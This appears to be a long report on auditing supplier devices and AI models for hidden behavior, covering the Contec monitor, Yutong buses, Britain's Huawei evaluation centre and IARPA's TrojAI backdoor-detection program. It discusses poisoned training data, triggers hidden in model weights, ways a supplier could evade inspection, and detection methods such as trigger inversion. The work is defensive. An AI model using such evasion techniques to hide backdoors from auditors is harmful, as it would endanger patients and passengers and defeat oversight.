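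FDA staff inspected Contec's factory in June 2025, and the agency described their findings in an October warning letter, *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025). Contec had not properly applied its own risk management procedure to the CMS8000's software. Its cybersecurity plan took effect on June 5, four days before the inspection began, although in March the company had closed the corrective action that called for the plan. Contec had also sent customers a recall notice containing a paragraph that was missing from the FDA's copy. The FDA moved to detain all of Contec's devices at the US border until the company corrects the violations. In the letter, the FDA did not accuse Contec of planting a backdoor. The poor procedures are consistent with careless design, but they also make it less likely that reliable records exist to confirm that explanation.

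Florida's attorney general went further, alleging that Contec had concealed serious security problems. His office subpoenaed Contec and Epsimed (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices*, 2025). It has since apparently written to several other device makers to demand audits of their ties to China and of where their patient data goes (Cooley, *Florida Attorney General Launches 'CHINA Prevention Unit' Targeting Foreign Adversary Data Sharing*, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the FDA in a letter to review Chinese-made devices it had cleared before March 29, 2023, when stricter security rules took effect.

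### What US law asks of makers before sale

Those rules come from section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They apply to new applications for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. The FDA reads the internet condition broadly, so even a USB port can meet it. According to Englert, the CMS8000 reached the market around 2005, long before the rules existed.

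Under section 524B, a maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and must supply security updates. It must provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, makers and hospitals can check these lists to see which devices contain it.

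An SBOM is much less useful against hidden behavior, because it identifies components without describing what they do. A complete SBOM for the CMS8000 would have listed Linux and perhaps Contec's "monitor" program as a single entry, but not the copying function inside that program. For an AI device, the list might name the software library that runs the model. Chase and colleagues suggest makers extend SBOMs to cover AI components, but an entry giving a model's name and version would reveal nothing about its weights.

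The FDA explains how it expects makers to meet these duties in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance issued on February 3. The new edition makes only minor changes, mostly to match a revised quality regulation, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The guidance recommends a machine-readable SBOM and an analysis of how an attacker might get into the device, according to a summary by the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber. An application that lacks the legally required information can stall at the first screening.

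The FDA published its broadest guidance on AI-enabled devices as a draft on January 7, 2025, and had not finalized it as of a May review (Chen, 2026). An FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's "B-list" of planned guidance, behind its main priorities. In the draft, the FDA asks makers to describe the data they used to train and test a model, and names poisoned training data as a threat. The FDA has finalized a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on plans that let a maker agree on future changes to an AI model with the agency in advance, rather than apply again for each one. The model in a hospital may therefore differ from the one the FDA originally reviewed.

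Section 524B does not require a maker to disclose where a model came from, hand over its weights or training data, or test it for backdoors. The guidance can't impose these duties because its recommendations are nonbinding, and the AI draft would still be nonbinding once final. FDA reviewers can ask for more information about an application, but a buyer cannot assume that they asked for any of this or that anyone searched the model for a trigger.

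### If the hidden behavior had been in a model

Suppose the CMS8000 had contained an AI model that read the heart signal and raised an alarm for dangerous rhythms. Suppose also that its supplier had trained it to stay silent whenever a certain faint pattern appeared in the signal, and that the model never used the network.

The recording that started CISA's investigation would then have contained nothing odd about the model, and the firmware would have contained no address to search for. The monitor would also have passed the test with the fake patient, unless the test signal happened to contain the pattern.

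Claroty's method of reading the memory chip would still have recovered the model, but it would not have explained what the model did. The decompiled code would show the monitor loading the weights and doing arithmetic with them, and that code could be identical for a model with no hidden behavior. Contec's copying function was a list of commands that an engineer could follow from top to bottom. As Chase and colleagues point out, there is no good way to step through an AI model's logic the same way and learn why it made a particular decision.

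The firmware search could still expose a hidden condition in the ordinary code around the model, as it did in Volkswagen's cars. But if the behavior were in the weights themselves, an auditor would also have no error messages, no button to press and no address to look up in a manual as clues to intent. An auditor who found the pattern by chance would still have to rule out a natural trigger. Disconnecting the monitor from the network, the agencies' main advice, would not have stopped the model from missing the same alarms.

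## Yutong buses in Oslo: testing a vehicle its maker can update

In the summer of 2025, a team working for Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighboring Akershus, examined two electric buses inside a disused mine. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese company that makes more electric buses than any other, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. The team found that Yutong could use the mobile network to reach the system controlling its bus's battery and power supply, and so could in theory stop the bus. The team reported no sign that Yutong had ever done so. Although the test did not involve an AI model, it dealt with a problem that affects audits of any connected device, which is that the maker can replace the software after the audit.

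### Why the team used a mine

Tor Indstøy, a risk manager at the telecom company Telenor, and Arild Tjomsland, an adviser at the University of South-Eastern Norway, had started with Indstøy's own car, a Chinese NIO ES8. *Lion Cage*, their slide deck, reports that the car exchanged data around the clock, even when it appeared to be off. About 90% of the data packets went to China, and 70% used heavy encryption and an unknown protocol. The team could therefore see where most of the data went but not what it contained.

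They set out two scenarios for the buses. In the first, called "Kill Switch", someone disables the buses remotely or threatens to. In the second, "Lutvann", the buses' cameras become part of a moving surveillance network.

Ruter tested in a mine at Franzefoss in Sandvika, just outside Oslo, according to Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses*. The mine blocked all outside radio signals, so the engineers could work without interference, according to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*. On a street, a connected bus may receive new instructions during a test, and its maker may be able to see that it is being tested. Underground, any signal comes from the bus or the team's own equipment.

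Isolating the bus also cuts it off from the maker's servers and, like the Contec monitor, it might show some behavior only after a server responds. Its software could also use a long loss of signal to detect a test. An auditor should therefore also record the bus's network traffic in normal service.

### What the team found

The Yutong bus had a Romanian SIM card that gave the maker access to the battery and power controls so that it could update software and run diagnostics, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Indstøy and Tjomsland conclude that Yutong could use this access to change, disable or destroy software on the bus, which makes the "Kill Switch" scenario possible. Neither they nor Ruter describe an actual shutdown. They established that the access exists and inferred that Yutong could use it to stop a bus. That is a small inference,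 since software that manages a battery can presumably also cut off the power.

Nobody could have driven the bus remotely, and Ruter reported that its cameras had no internet connection. According to the testers' slides, the exterior cameras were isolated on both buses, but the interior cameras were online and connected to a partner in Sweden. Ruter's statement therefore seems accurate only for the exterior cameras. The difference matters to passengers, although the slides don't indicate that Yutong could see the interior images.

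The team also found flaws in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong. Ruter says the platform's provider has since fixed them. An audit of the bus alone would have missed these flaws, which are part of a wider pattern. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* describes a study of 413 car software vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and 2024, in which researchers found that the weak points had shifted from the car's own computers to connected apps and cloud services.

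The VDL bus passed both scenarios, but it was a weak comparison because it couldn't receive over-the-air updates, which left the team no such access to assess. Ruter called the VDL buses "not that interesting". The two buses also differed in age as well as origin, so a new European bus might have given the same result as the Yutong. The new Mercedes eIntouro, for example, also takes over-the-air updates, according to Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*. To learn whether origin makes a difference, Ruter would have needed to test Chinese and European buses of the same age that both accept updates.

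### Yutong's reply

Yutong called remote intervention "technically impossible". According to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, Yutong said that its update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Yutong also said it stores data from its buses in the EU on servers in Frankfurt and uses it only for maintenance and improvement.

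Much of this reply addresses a claim Ruter did not make, that Yutong could steer or brake a bus. Ruter claimed that Yutong could reach the battery and power supply, and a bus without power stops even if no one can control its brakes remotely. The two accounts do conflict on propulsion and on what an update can change. An engineer could settle both points by tracing the wiring from the modem and checking which control units accept new software through it. An engineer could also test whether updates require the operator's approval, but if software on the bus enforces that requirement, a later update might remove it.

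John Deere used this kind of access to shut down combine harvesters that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine and moved to Chechnya, an example from Norway's security authority that Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2025), the country's public transport association, cites in a letter. In Australia, the security firm Fortify Labs simulated how a maker could abuse its access to a BYD pickup truck. BYD objected that a "hacker" had tapped into the truck's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). Fortify Labs acknowledges in *BYD Shark 6* (2026) that it assumed the maker's access and never investigated how an outsider might gain it. The simulation is therefore evidence of what a maker could do with such access, not of any misuse by BYD.

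### The Danish and British reviews

Movia, which buys bus services for eastern Denmark, asked the Danish civil security agency about Chinese buses. The agency replied on September 3, 2025 that it knew of no case of anyone remotely deactivating an electric bus. It also advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component shared by many buses could allow an attack on the whole fleet. The agency wrote about two months before Ruter's announcement, so it was not assessing Ruter's findings. Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025) contains both the letter and a Movia fact note.

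Movia's fleet also shows how hard it can be to define a Chinese bus. News reports put the number of Chinese buses at 469. The note's count is 420 buses from Yutong, BYD and Golden Dragon, out of 613 in weekday service. The other 49 are apparently from Ebusco, a mainly European-owned company based in the Netherlands that has its buses assembled in China from mostly Chinese components.

In September 2026, Movia released an assessment by the consultancy EY that found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. Yutong scored 100% for documented alignment on software updates. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. A maker planning to misuse its update system could have the same paperwork, so the score is weak evidence against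 hidden behavior.

According to RSIS, Britain concluded its investigation on January 3, 2026 and agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was technically possible, but found no evidence of sabotage. There appears to be no official document supporting this account. On January 8, a transport minister, Lord Hendy, told the House of Lords that the government was still looking into the reports from Norway, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). RSIS also dates Ruter's test to November 5, 2025, which is after Ruter published the results. Its account of the British conclusion therefore needs better support.

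The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, wrote to Parliament's Transport Committee on May 22, and the committee published her letter on June 3. She wrote that England had just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of all buses there. Officials had concluded that the update procedures met the government's security expectations. These require that updates "are not undertaken remotely" and take place in a workshop or garage, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). The officials based their conclusion on discussions and on assessments by the agency that approves vehicle types.

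The letter and the January report could both be right, because Alexander described how updates are done in Britain, while RSIS described what is technically possible. A bus that gets its updates in a garage may still have a modem that the maker can reach. Buses from one maker can also differ between countries. According to RSIS, Singapore's transport authority said its 20 Yutong buses, in service since 2020, cannot receive over-the-air updates. An auditor in Britain would have to open a British bus to find out what it contains.

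### A verdict covers one software version

Ruter's team examined one Yutong bus with the software it had that summer, so a later update could make some of the findings out of date. An update can't connect the exterior cameras to the modem if no cable runs between them, but it can if only a software setting keeps them disconnected. An audit report should make clear which of its conclusions depend on hardware and which on software.

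Updates can also differ between buses. Ruter found that Yutong has direct access to each bus, so the maker might be able to send unusual software to a single vehicle, or remove a hidden behavior before an inspection and restore it later. To guard against this, the operator can record a hash of the software on every bus. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and for practical purposes it changes whenever the file does. The operator should read the software with its own equipment, because the bus's software could be written to report the expected hash.

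The audit may have to remain useful for up to 14 years, because Movia's contracts can run that long and Movia cannot demand replacement buses during that period. With one update a month, a bus on a 14-year contract would receive 168 updates after its first inspection.

### Holding and inspecting updates

Because the bus has a simple design, its critical systems have only one connection to the outside world. Ruter's main protection is to put a firewall on that connection to control which traffic gets through. Ruter is also introducing a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect an update before it reaches the bus.

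If Yutong encrypts its updates, Ruter will need the key or Yutong's help to read them, even if it delays installing them. Without either, Ruter could install an update on one bus kept out of service and read the software from that bus's memory, much as Claroty did with the Contec monitor. Engineers could then compare the new version with the old one, test the bus and release the update to the rest of the fleet.

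Delaying an update is also risky, because the update may fix a flaw that attackers already know about. Doing without remote updates is another option. Members of Norway's transport association asked whether operators want them at all, according to minutes published by Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2026). Norway's transport ministry has ordered a study, due by February 1, 2027, of whether buses can run for long periods without a network connection (Samferdselsdepartementet, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18*, 2026).

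Ruter is also tightening the security terms in its purchasing contracts, and Movia plans clearer terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting. In August 2026, Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) proposed further steps. The ministry wants a substantial share of buses to come from countries with which Norway cooperates on security, and would let buyers depart from zero-emission rules if security requires it. It considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack their own vehicle brands, and accepts that the weaknesses can affect any modern bus. Its main concern is dependence on a few suppliers, which would be a problem even if audits found nothing wrong. It has not proposed a ban like the US one on certain Chinese and Russian vehicle software.

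### What the UN rules cover

Two United Nations regulations set the basic cybersecurity and software update requirements for vehicles sold in the EU, and Britain recently adopted both. Regulation 155 requires a maker to have a certified system for managing security risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type and watch for attacks after sale. Regulation 156 requires the maker to keep track of software versions, protect updates against tampering and assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the maker must go back to them.

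Indstøy and Tjomsland slightly overstate the problem when they criticize this kind of approval for certifying a process without testing the result, because Regulation 155 requires tests on a sample vehicle. But those tests check that the maker has put its documented protections in place, and do not search for behavior it left out of the documents.

Both regulations rely on the maker to defend the vehicle, so they offer little protection against the maker itself. For example, a digital signature can prove that an update came from Yutong unaltered, but a harmful update from Yutong would have an equally valid signature. Regulation 156 also lets the company that wrote an update make the first decision about whether it needs new approval.

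### If the update contains new model weights

Ruter compares its current buses to a car from 2016. Indstøy and Tjomsland expect driver assistance and self-driving functions to tie the cameras, controls and network connection so closely together that nobody will be able to isolate them. This is close to happening. In November, *Førerløse biler med teknologi fra Kina på vej til København* (Sjöberg, 2026) reported that driverless vehicles with Chinese technology are on their way to Copenhagen.

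Suppose Ruter holds back an update for such a bus and finds that it contains a new version of the pedestrian detector. If the detector were ordinary code, comparing the two versions might lead an engineer to a few changed functions to read. But retraining a model may change nearly every weight, even if the maker only added some pictures of snowy streets to the training data. Comparing the weights would then show that the model had changed, but almost nothing about why.

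Instead, the auditor can compare the two models' outputs. If Ruter runs both models on 100,000 recorded images from Oslo and they disagree on 2%, reviewing those 2,000 images at a minute each would take about 33 hours. This is a good way to find out whether the new model misses more cyclists at dusk, but it will not reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the recordings.

Inspecting the weights may help, if the supplier provides them and Ruter can confirm that the model in the update was compiled from those weights. But Ruter would have to repeat the inspection for every new model, and a dishonest supplier would need to get only one bad update through. If the check wrongly flags 5% of clean models, 168 monthly updates over a 14-year contract would produce about eight false alarms. Each time, Ruter would have to decide whether to keep the fleet on old software.

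Ruter's best chance to make testing updates manageable is before it buys the bus. The contract could require the supplier to hand over the model's weights, describe what changed in the training data, and let Ruter return to the previous model. It could also require security fixes and new models to come in separate packages, so that Ruter can install an urgent fix the same day and spend several weeks testing a new pedestrian detector.

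## Britain's Huawei evaluation centre: inspecting a supplier's source code

From November 2010, engineers in Banbury, England, examined the source code of equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British phone and broadband networks. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, so the engineers could see far more than the teams that studied the Contec monitor or the Yutong bus. They reported several hundred flaws and other issues in 2018 alone, but for years they could not show that the code they were reading was the code running in British networks. The engineers examined ordinary software, but an auditor who receives an AI model's weights has much the same problem.

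### A supplier's laboratory under government direction

Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) and employed its staff. In June 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether such a laboratory could be independent, and recommended that its staff work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that Huawei employees would get full access to the company's code and designers, whereas outsiders would be hindered by Huawei's nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. A hospital's auditor could face the same obstacle if a device maker licensed its model from another company.

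Darroch recommended tighter oversight instead. GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff, and a new board would oversee the centre from 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and BT and Vodafone had seats. The NCSC made the final decision on which products the engineers examined, and all permanent staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers.

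The government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence every year. The auditors looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning, reporting and Huawei's cooperation. They did not assess the quality of the technical work or the security of the centre's building and computers, so a good result was evidence against interference by Huawei's managers but not against a break-in.

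The auditors found no major concerns but did find lapses. In 2019 Huawei delivered five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests late. Three of the centre's reports reached Huawei before their formal release to the NCSC or the network operators, although the issues in them were minor. In 2020 six of nine hardware deliveries were late. The board separately disclosed that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products that year. This seems more worrying, because a supplier with something to hide would benefit most from influencing what inspectors examine.

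### What the engineers found

The centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The figures below come from the 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report*, each of which covers the previous year's technical work.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Flaws and issues | Shipped software matched to source code |
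|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | "Significant number" | One product, not yet in use |
| 2018 | 39 | Several hundred | Checks on further products unfinished |
| 2019 | 42 | Significantly more than in 2018 | Eight builds |
| 2020 | 24 | No total given | Eight builds |

The pandemic caused much of the drop in evaluations in 2020, because staff could do the sensitive work only on site. The NCSC attributed the rise in flaws found in 2019 to better detection and a few badly written components, not to a decline in the quality of Huawei's products.

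Many of the flaws were basic, such as default passwords and code that let an incoming message overrun the memory set aside for it. The engineers also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had only six copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

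One finding in the base station looked like deliberate concealment. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory. In some places, a line of code redefined a safe function's name so that it ran the unsafe function instead, and anyone reading the rest of the program would have seen only the safe name. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". The developers probably wanted to pass Huawei's own checks with little effort, so the misleading code, as with Contec, was not necessarily a backdoor.

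In 2019 the engineers found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that disabled other layers of protection. An auditor who saw only that command might well suspect sabotage, but the NCSC attributed it to Huawei's poor process for fixing flaws.

In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering and warned that many kinds of attackers could exploit the defects. This judgment offers limited reassurance, because it covers only the defects the engineers found, and for most of this period they could not be sure they had the right code.

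That uncertainty was the main reason the board changed its verdict. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later the board could offer "only limited assurance", because nobody could trace the software in British networks back to the source code in Banbury. It was also concerned that some critical third-party software would lose its maker's support while the equipment was still in use. By 2019 the board also cited the general quality of Huawei's engineering, and its verdict stayed the same through the 2020 report.

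### Matching shipped software to source code

Network equipment runs a binary, the compiled form of a program, so a dishonest supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from something else. To rule this out, inspectors can compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the shipped file. If the build is reproducible and the supplier shipped a binary made from that code, the two files match bit for bit and have the same hash.

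Builds often fail this test even when the supplier is honest. Many tools write the date and time into the file, so compiling the same code an hour later gives a different binary. Compilers can also produce different instructions depending on their version, the computer's settings, or the order in which parallel tasks finish. Third-party components are also a problem, because the supplier may have only their binaries or may have lost track of which versions it used. The usual solution is to fix the recorded date, list the exact version of every tool and component, and start each build on a clean machine.

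Huawei's process had nearly all of these problems. The centre first tried to match a binary to its source in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei finished replacing the partial packages with complete ones in late 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The centre's engineers had therefore spent much of its first seven years reviewing incomplete programs.

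Huawei and the centre chose four products for a trial. Even with the full code, by mid-2018 they could rebuild only one of them, a device for broadband networks. No British operator could install the rebuilt version, because it depended on other software versions that British networks could not accommodate.

When the engineers investigated, they found build machines with source code left over from earlier jobs and tools installed several times over. Some compilers were long out of date and gave varying results. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. In 2019 the centre and the NCSC doubted that it was worth fixing products one at a time and wanted Huawei to redesign its build process from scratch.

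Huawei didn't do that, but it improved the process for particular products. In 2019 the centre verified eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board also reported eight for 2020, but didn't make clear whether they were the same ones. Huawei promised matching builds for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC had doubted that the matching would last, because Huawei was still doing it as a special project for Britain and not as part of its normal software development.

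Even the successful matches had limits. The centre required the two files to be equivalent, but not necessarily identical, with every difference explained. That is reasonable for a difference such as a date, but changing a single byte can reverse a condition in a program, so one unexplained byte leaves room for a hidden behavior. A match also applies to only one version, and in 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them.

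A match also doesn't show that the source code is safe, as the board pointed out. It may not show that the binary does only what the source code describes. If the inspectors use the supplier's compiler and that compiler inserts a backdoor, the inspectors' binary and the supplier's binary will both contain the backdoor and will still match. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this attack in a 1984 lecture.

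### Doing the same for an AI model

For an AI model, the counterpart of source code is the training data, the training code and the random seeds. Seeds are numbers that determine the model's initial weights and the order in which it processes the examples. An auditor with all of these could retrain the model and compare the new weights with the supplier's. The two sets of weights would seldom be identical, even if the supplier had been honest.

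The cause is rounding. In the 32-bit number format common in training, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split each large sum into many parallel parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between runs and between types of chip. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences grow over thousands of steps. An auditor therefore can't tell from a mismatch whether anyone tampered with the model.

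Training can be repeated exactly if the software fixes the order of the arithmetic, though this usually slows it down. *Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) does this so that different kinds of chips produce identical results. If two parties run the same training and disagree, the method finds the first step where their results differ, and a referee needs to repeat only a small part of the calculation. An auditor could act as the second party to check a supplier's claim about how it trained a model.

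But a perfect match would prove less for a model than for software, because an inspector can't read training data the way an engineer reads code. Suppose a supplier poisoned 1,000 of a million training images. A faithful retraining would reproduce the backdoor. Looking at every image for five seconds would take almost 1,400 hours, and the trigger could be too faint to notice.

Signed training records would help an auditor check that the supplier used the data it disclosed. While training the model, the supplier saves the weights at intervals and signs a hash of each copy, along with hashes of the data and code. The supplier can't later change its account without contradicting these signatures. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose a broader system of this kind in *Atlas*, with verifiable records for each stage of a model's development.

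The auditor can test such a record by repeating part of the training and checking that it leads from one saved copy to the next. If the record has 1,000 intervals and the supplier falsified 50 of them, an auditor who repeats 50 at random has about a 93% chance of including at least one of the falsified ones. If the supplier falsified only one, the chance is 5%. A little extra training may be enough to add a backdoor, so an auditor who can repeat every interval should do so.

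Checking that the weights have not changed since an audit is much easier, because their hashes can be compared just as those of a bus's software can. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs a list of the hashes of all a model's files. A buyer can then confirm who signed the model and that nobody has altered it since. Like the signature on a Yutong update, this does not protect against a supplier that signs a harmful file.

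If the device contains only a compiled model, the hash of the weights won't match anything in it. The auditor would have to rebuild the compiled model from the supplied weights and compare it with the file read from the device. This is far more practical than retraining, but the supplier would need to provide the compression settings, any sample data used to choose them, and the exact compiler version. Some AI compilers time several ways of performing an operation and keep the fastest, so the supplier must also save those choices. Otherwise, two builds may differ even if neither was tampered with.

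A match would show that the device's model came from the weights the auditor inspected, although the compiler could still have changed the model's behavior. A hospital should ask for such a rebuild before it signs the contract. British officials started demanding proper version control from Huawei in 2010, when its equipment was already in British networks, and by 2019 they had eight verified builds.

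### What the centre was worth

The centre was most useful for finding accidental flaws and getting them fixed. For example, an NCSC review found that an old operating system in many Huawei products would lose its normal support in 2020. By the end of that year, only a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed attention. Huawei also fixed every flaw the centre reported in 2020. But the oversight board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality that year, so the centre's engineers could expect to keep finding the same kinds of mistakes.

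The centre was much weaker as a check for hidden behavior. Its published reports describe no confirmed backdoor, but for most products its engineers couldn't show that the binary was built from the source code they inspected. For those products, finding no backdoor is only modest evidence that none existed.

The government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks because of US sanctions, not because of anything the engineers found in the code. In January 2020 ministers still planned to let "high risk" suppliers provide up to 35% of the outer part of the network. In May the US tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from chips that depended on American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products, possibly with new and untested tools, and that it might be impossible to gain confidence in the redesigned products. The centre was legally part of Huawei's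 British business, so the sanctions also threatened to stop Huawei from sending it equipment and binaries to inspect.

On July 14, 2020, ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered the removal of existing equipment by the end of 2027 (UK Government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). The reversal would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years, according to Johnston's *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* (2020). In October 2022, the government made the 2027 deadline legally binding with orders to 35 operators (UK Government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

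The centre stayed open after the decision. In November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate company outside the sanctions, because older 5G equipment and some broadband equipment would stay in use for years. The NCSC had advised against removing all the equipment quickly, which it considered riskier than keeping it. The NCSC could offer even limited assurance about that equipment only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood.

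Few hospitals or transit operators could afford a similar centre. Britain's had about 39 staff and completed 42 product evaluations in its busiest year. At that rate, evaluating the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list would take 38 years. Most of those devices are far simpler than a 5G base station, so the work would take less time, but it would still make sense for hospitals to share one laboratory. Sharing works only if every hospital receives the same model, which hospitals can easily check by comparing the hashes of the files on their devices. A supplier that customizes its software for each customer, as Huawei did, would have to pay for a separate inspection of each version.

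## The TrojAI program: finding backdoors in a model's weights

Researchers look for statistical signs of a backdoor because nobody can read a model's weights the way the engineers in Banbury read Huawei's source code. The largest public test of this approach was IARPA's TrojAI program. The agency presented it to possible contractors in February 2019, started work in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. The best detectors were very good at identifying backdoored models that resembled the ones used to develop the detectors. They were less reliable on unfamiliar models, the kind a hospital or carmaker would usually have.

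### How the program tested detectors

The test teams, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them to imitate the situation of a buyer deciding whether to trust a supplier's model. Reese and colleagues report that the models included street-sign classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, simulated robots and language models.

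For the street-sign classifiers, the testers pasted signs onto photographs of streets, added a colored polygon to some signs and gave those images a wrong label. They also added the polygon to other kinds of sign but kept the correct label, so the model learned to respond to it on one kind only. Some triggers worked only in one color or one part of the image. Others were filters that changed the colors of the whole image.

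Each round had a public set of labeled models for practice and one or two hidden sets for scoring. Research teams submitted their detectors as finished software, and NIST ran them on machines without a network connection. This kept the researchers from studying the hidden models by hand. At first, NIST used a score that heavily penalized confident mistakes, and the teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

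TrojAI left out backdoors built into a model's architecture because a buyer can compare the architecture with a published design. This comparison works only if the supplier discloses the architecture and based it on a published one. Childress and colleagues warn that trigger inversion rarely helps against such backdoors, so a good TrojAI score is no evidence that a detector would find an architectural backdoor.

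### Statistics of the weights

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, and the changes may leave a pattern. In weight analysis, the auditor calculates summary figures for each layer of the supplier's model, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. The auditor does the same for many reference models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, and uses the figures to train a much simpler classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives a probability that the supplier's model has a backdoor. The auditor never runs the supplier's model, so this method requires neither test images nor knowledge of what the trigger looks like.

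*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern that an auditor can look for without reference models. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger makes the model classify every input as "speed limit 80", the model must give that answer for a much wider range of inputs than any other answer. The weights in that row therefore tend to have an unusually large sum. The check takes almost no computing, but it suits triggers that work on every kind of input, and many of the triggers in TrojAI worked on only one kind.

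*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes another method, which uses individual weights directly. It picks out the weights that best separate clean from backdoored reference models and combines them in a weighted sum. A network's internal units can be in any order without affecting its answers, so the 5,000th weight in one model may not correspond to the 5,000th in another. Sorting the weights by size avoids this problem. On classifiers of German traffic signs that had started training from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But on one group of TrojAI's street-sign models, which had started from a shared pretrained model, sorting lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the supplier started from random weights or a pretrained model, which is another reason to ask for training records.

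The main practical obstacle is the need for reference models. TrojAI gave the teams 288 of them for its September 2022 street-sign round. To check a lesion detector, a hospital would have to train a similar collection of models with the detector's architecture on similar images. Weight analysis also tends to get worse as models grow, because a large model has more spare weights over which a backdoor can spread. Reese and colleagues warn that compressing a model, by dropping weights or storing them with fewer digits, can also hide a backdoor's pattern or produce a similar one in a clean model. Checking the weights before compression avoids this problem but, as ImpNet showed, misses anything the compiler adds.

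### Searching for the trigger

In trigger inversion, the auditor picks one of the model's possible answers and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for almost any input. A few pixels may be enough if the model has a backdoor that produces that answer. A clean classifier should need a large patch, since making it classify any road sign as a stop sign more or less requires drawing a stop sign over it.

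The best-known early version is Neural Cleanse, published in 2019. It describes a patch with two grids of numbers the size of the image. The mask *m* sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and the pattern *d* sets the colors. Adding the patch to an image *x* gives

(1 − *m*)*x* + *md*.

The search starts with a random mask and pattern and adds the patch to a batch of clean images. It then calculates how a small change to each number in *m* and *d* would affect the total size of the mask and how often the model gives the chosen answer. It adjusts all the numbers slightly to shrink the mask and produce the chosen answer more often, and repeats this until the mask stops shrinking. The auditor runs the search once for every possible answer and compares the final masks.

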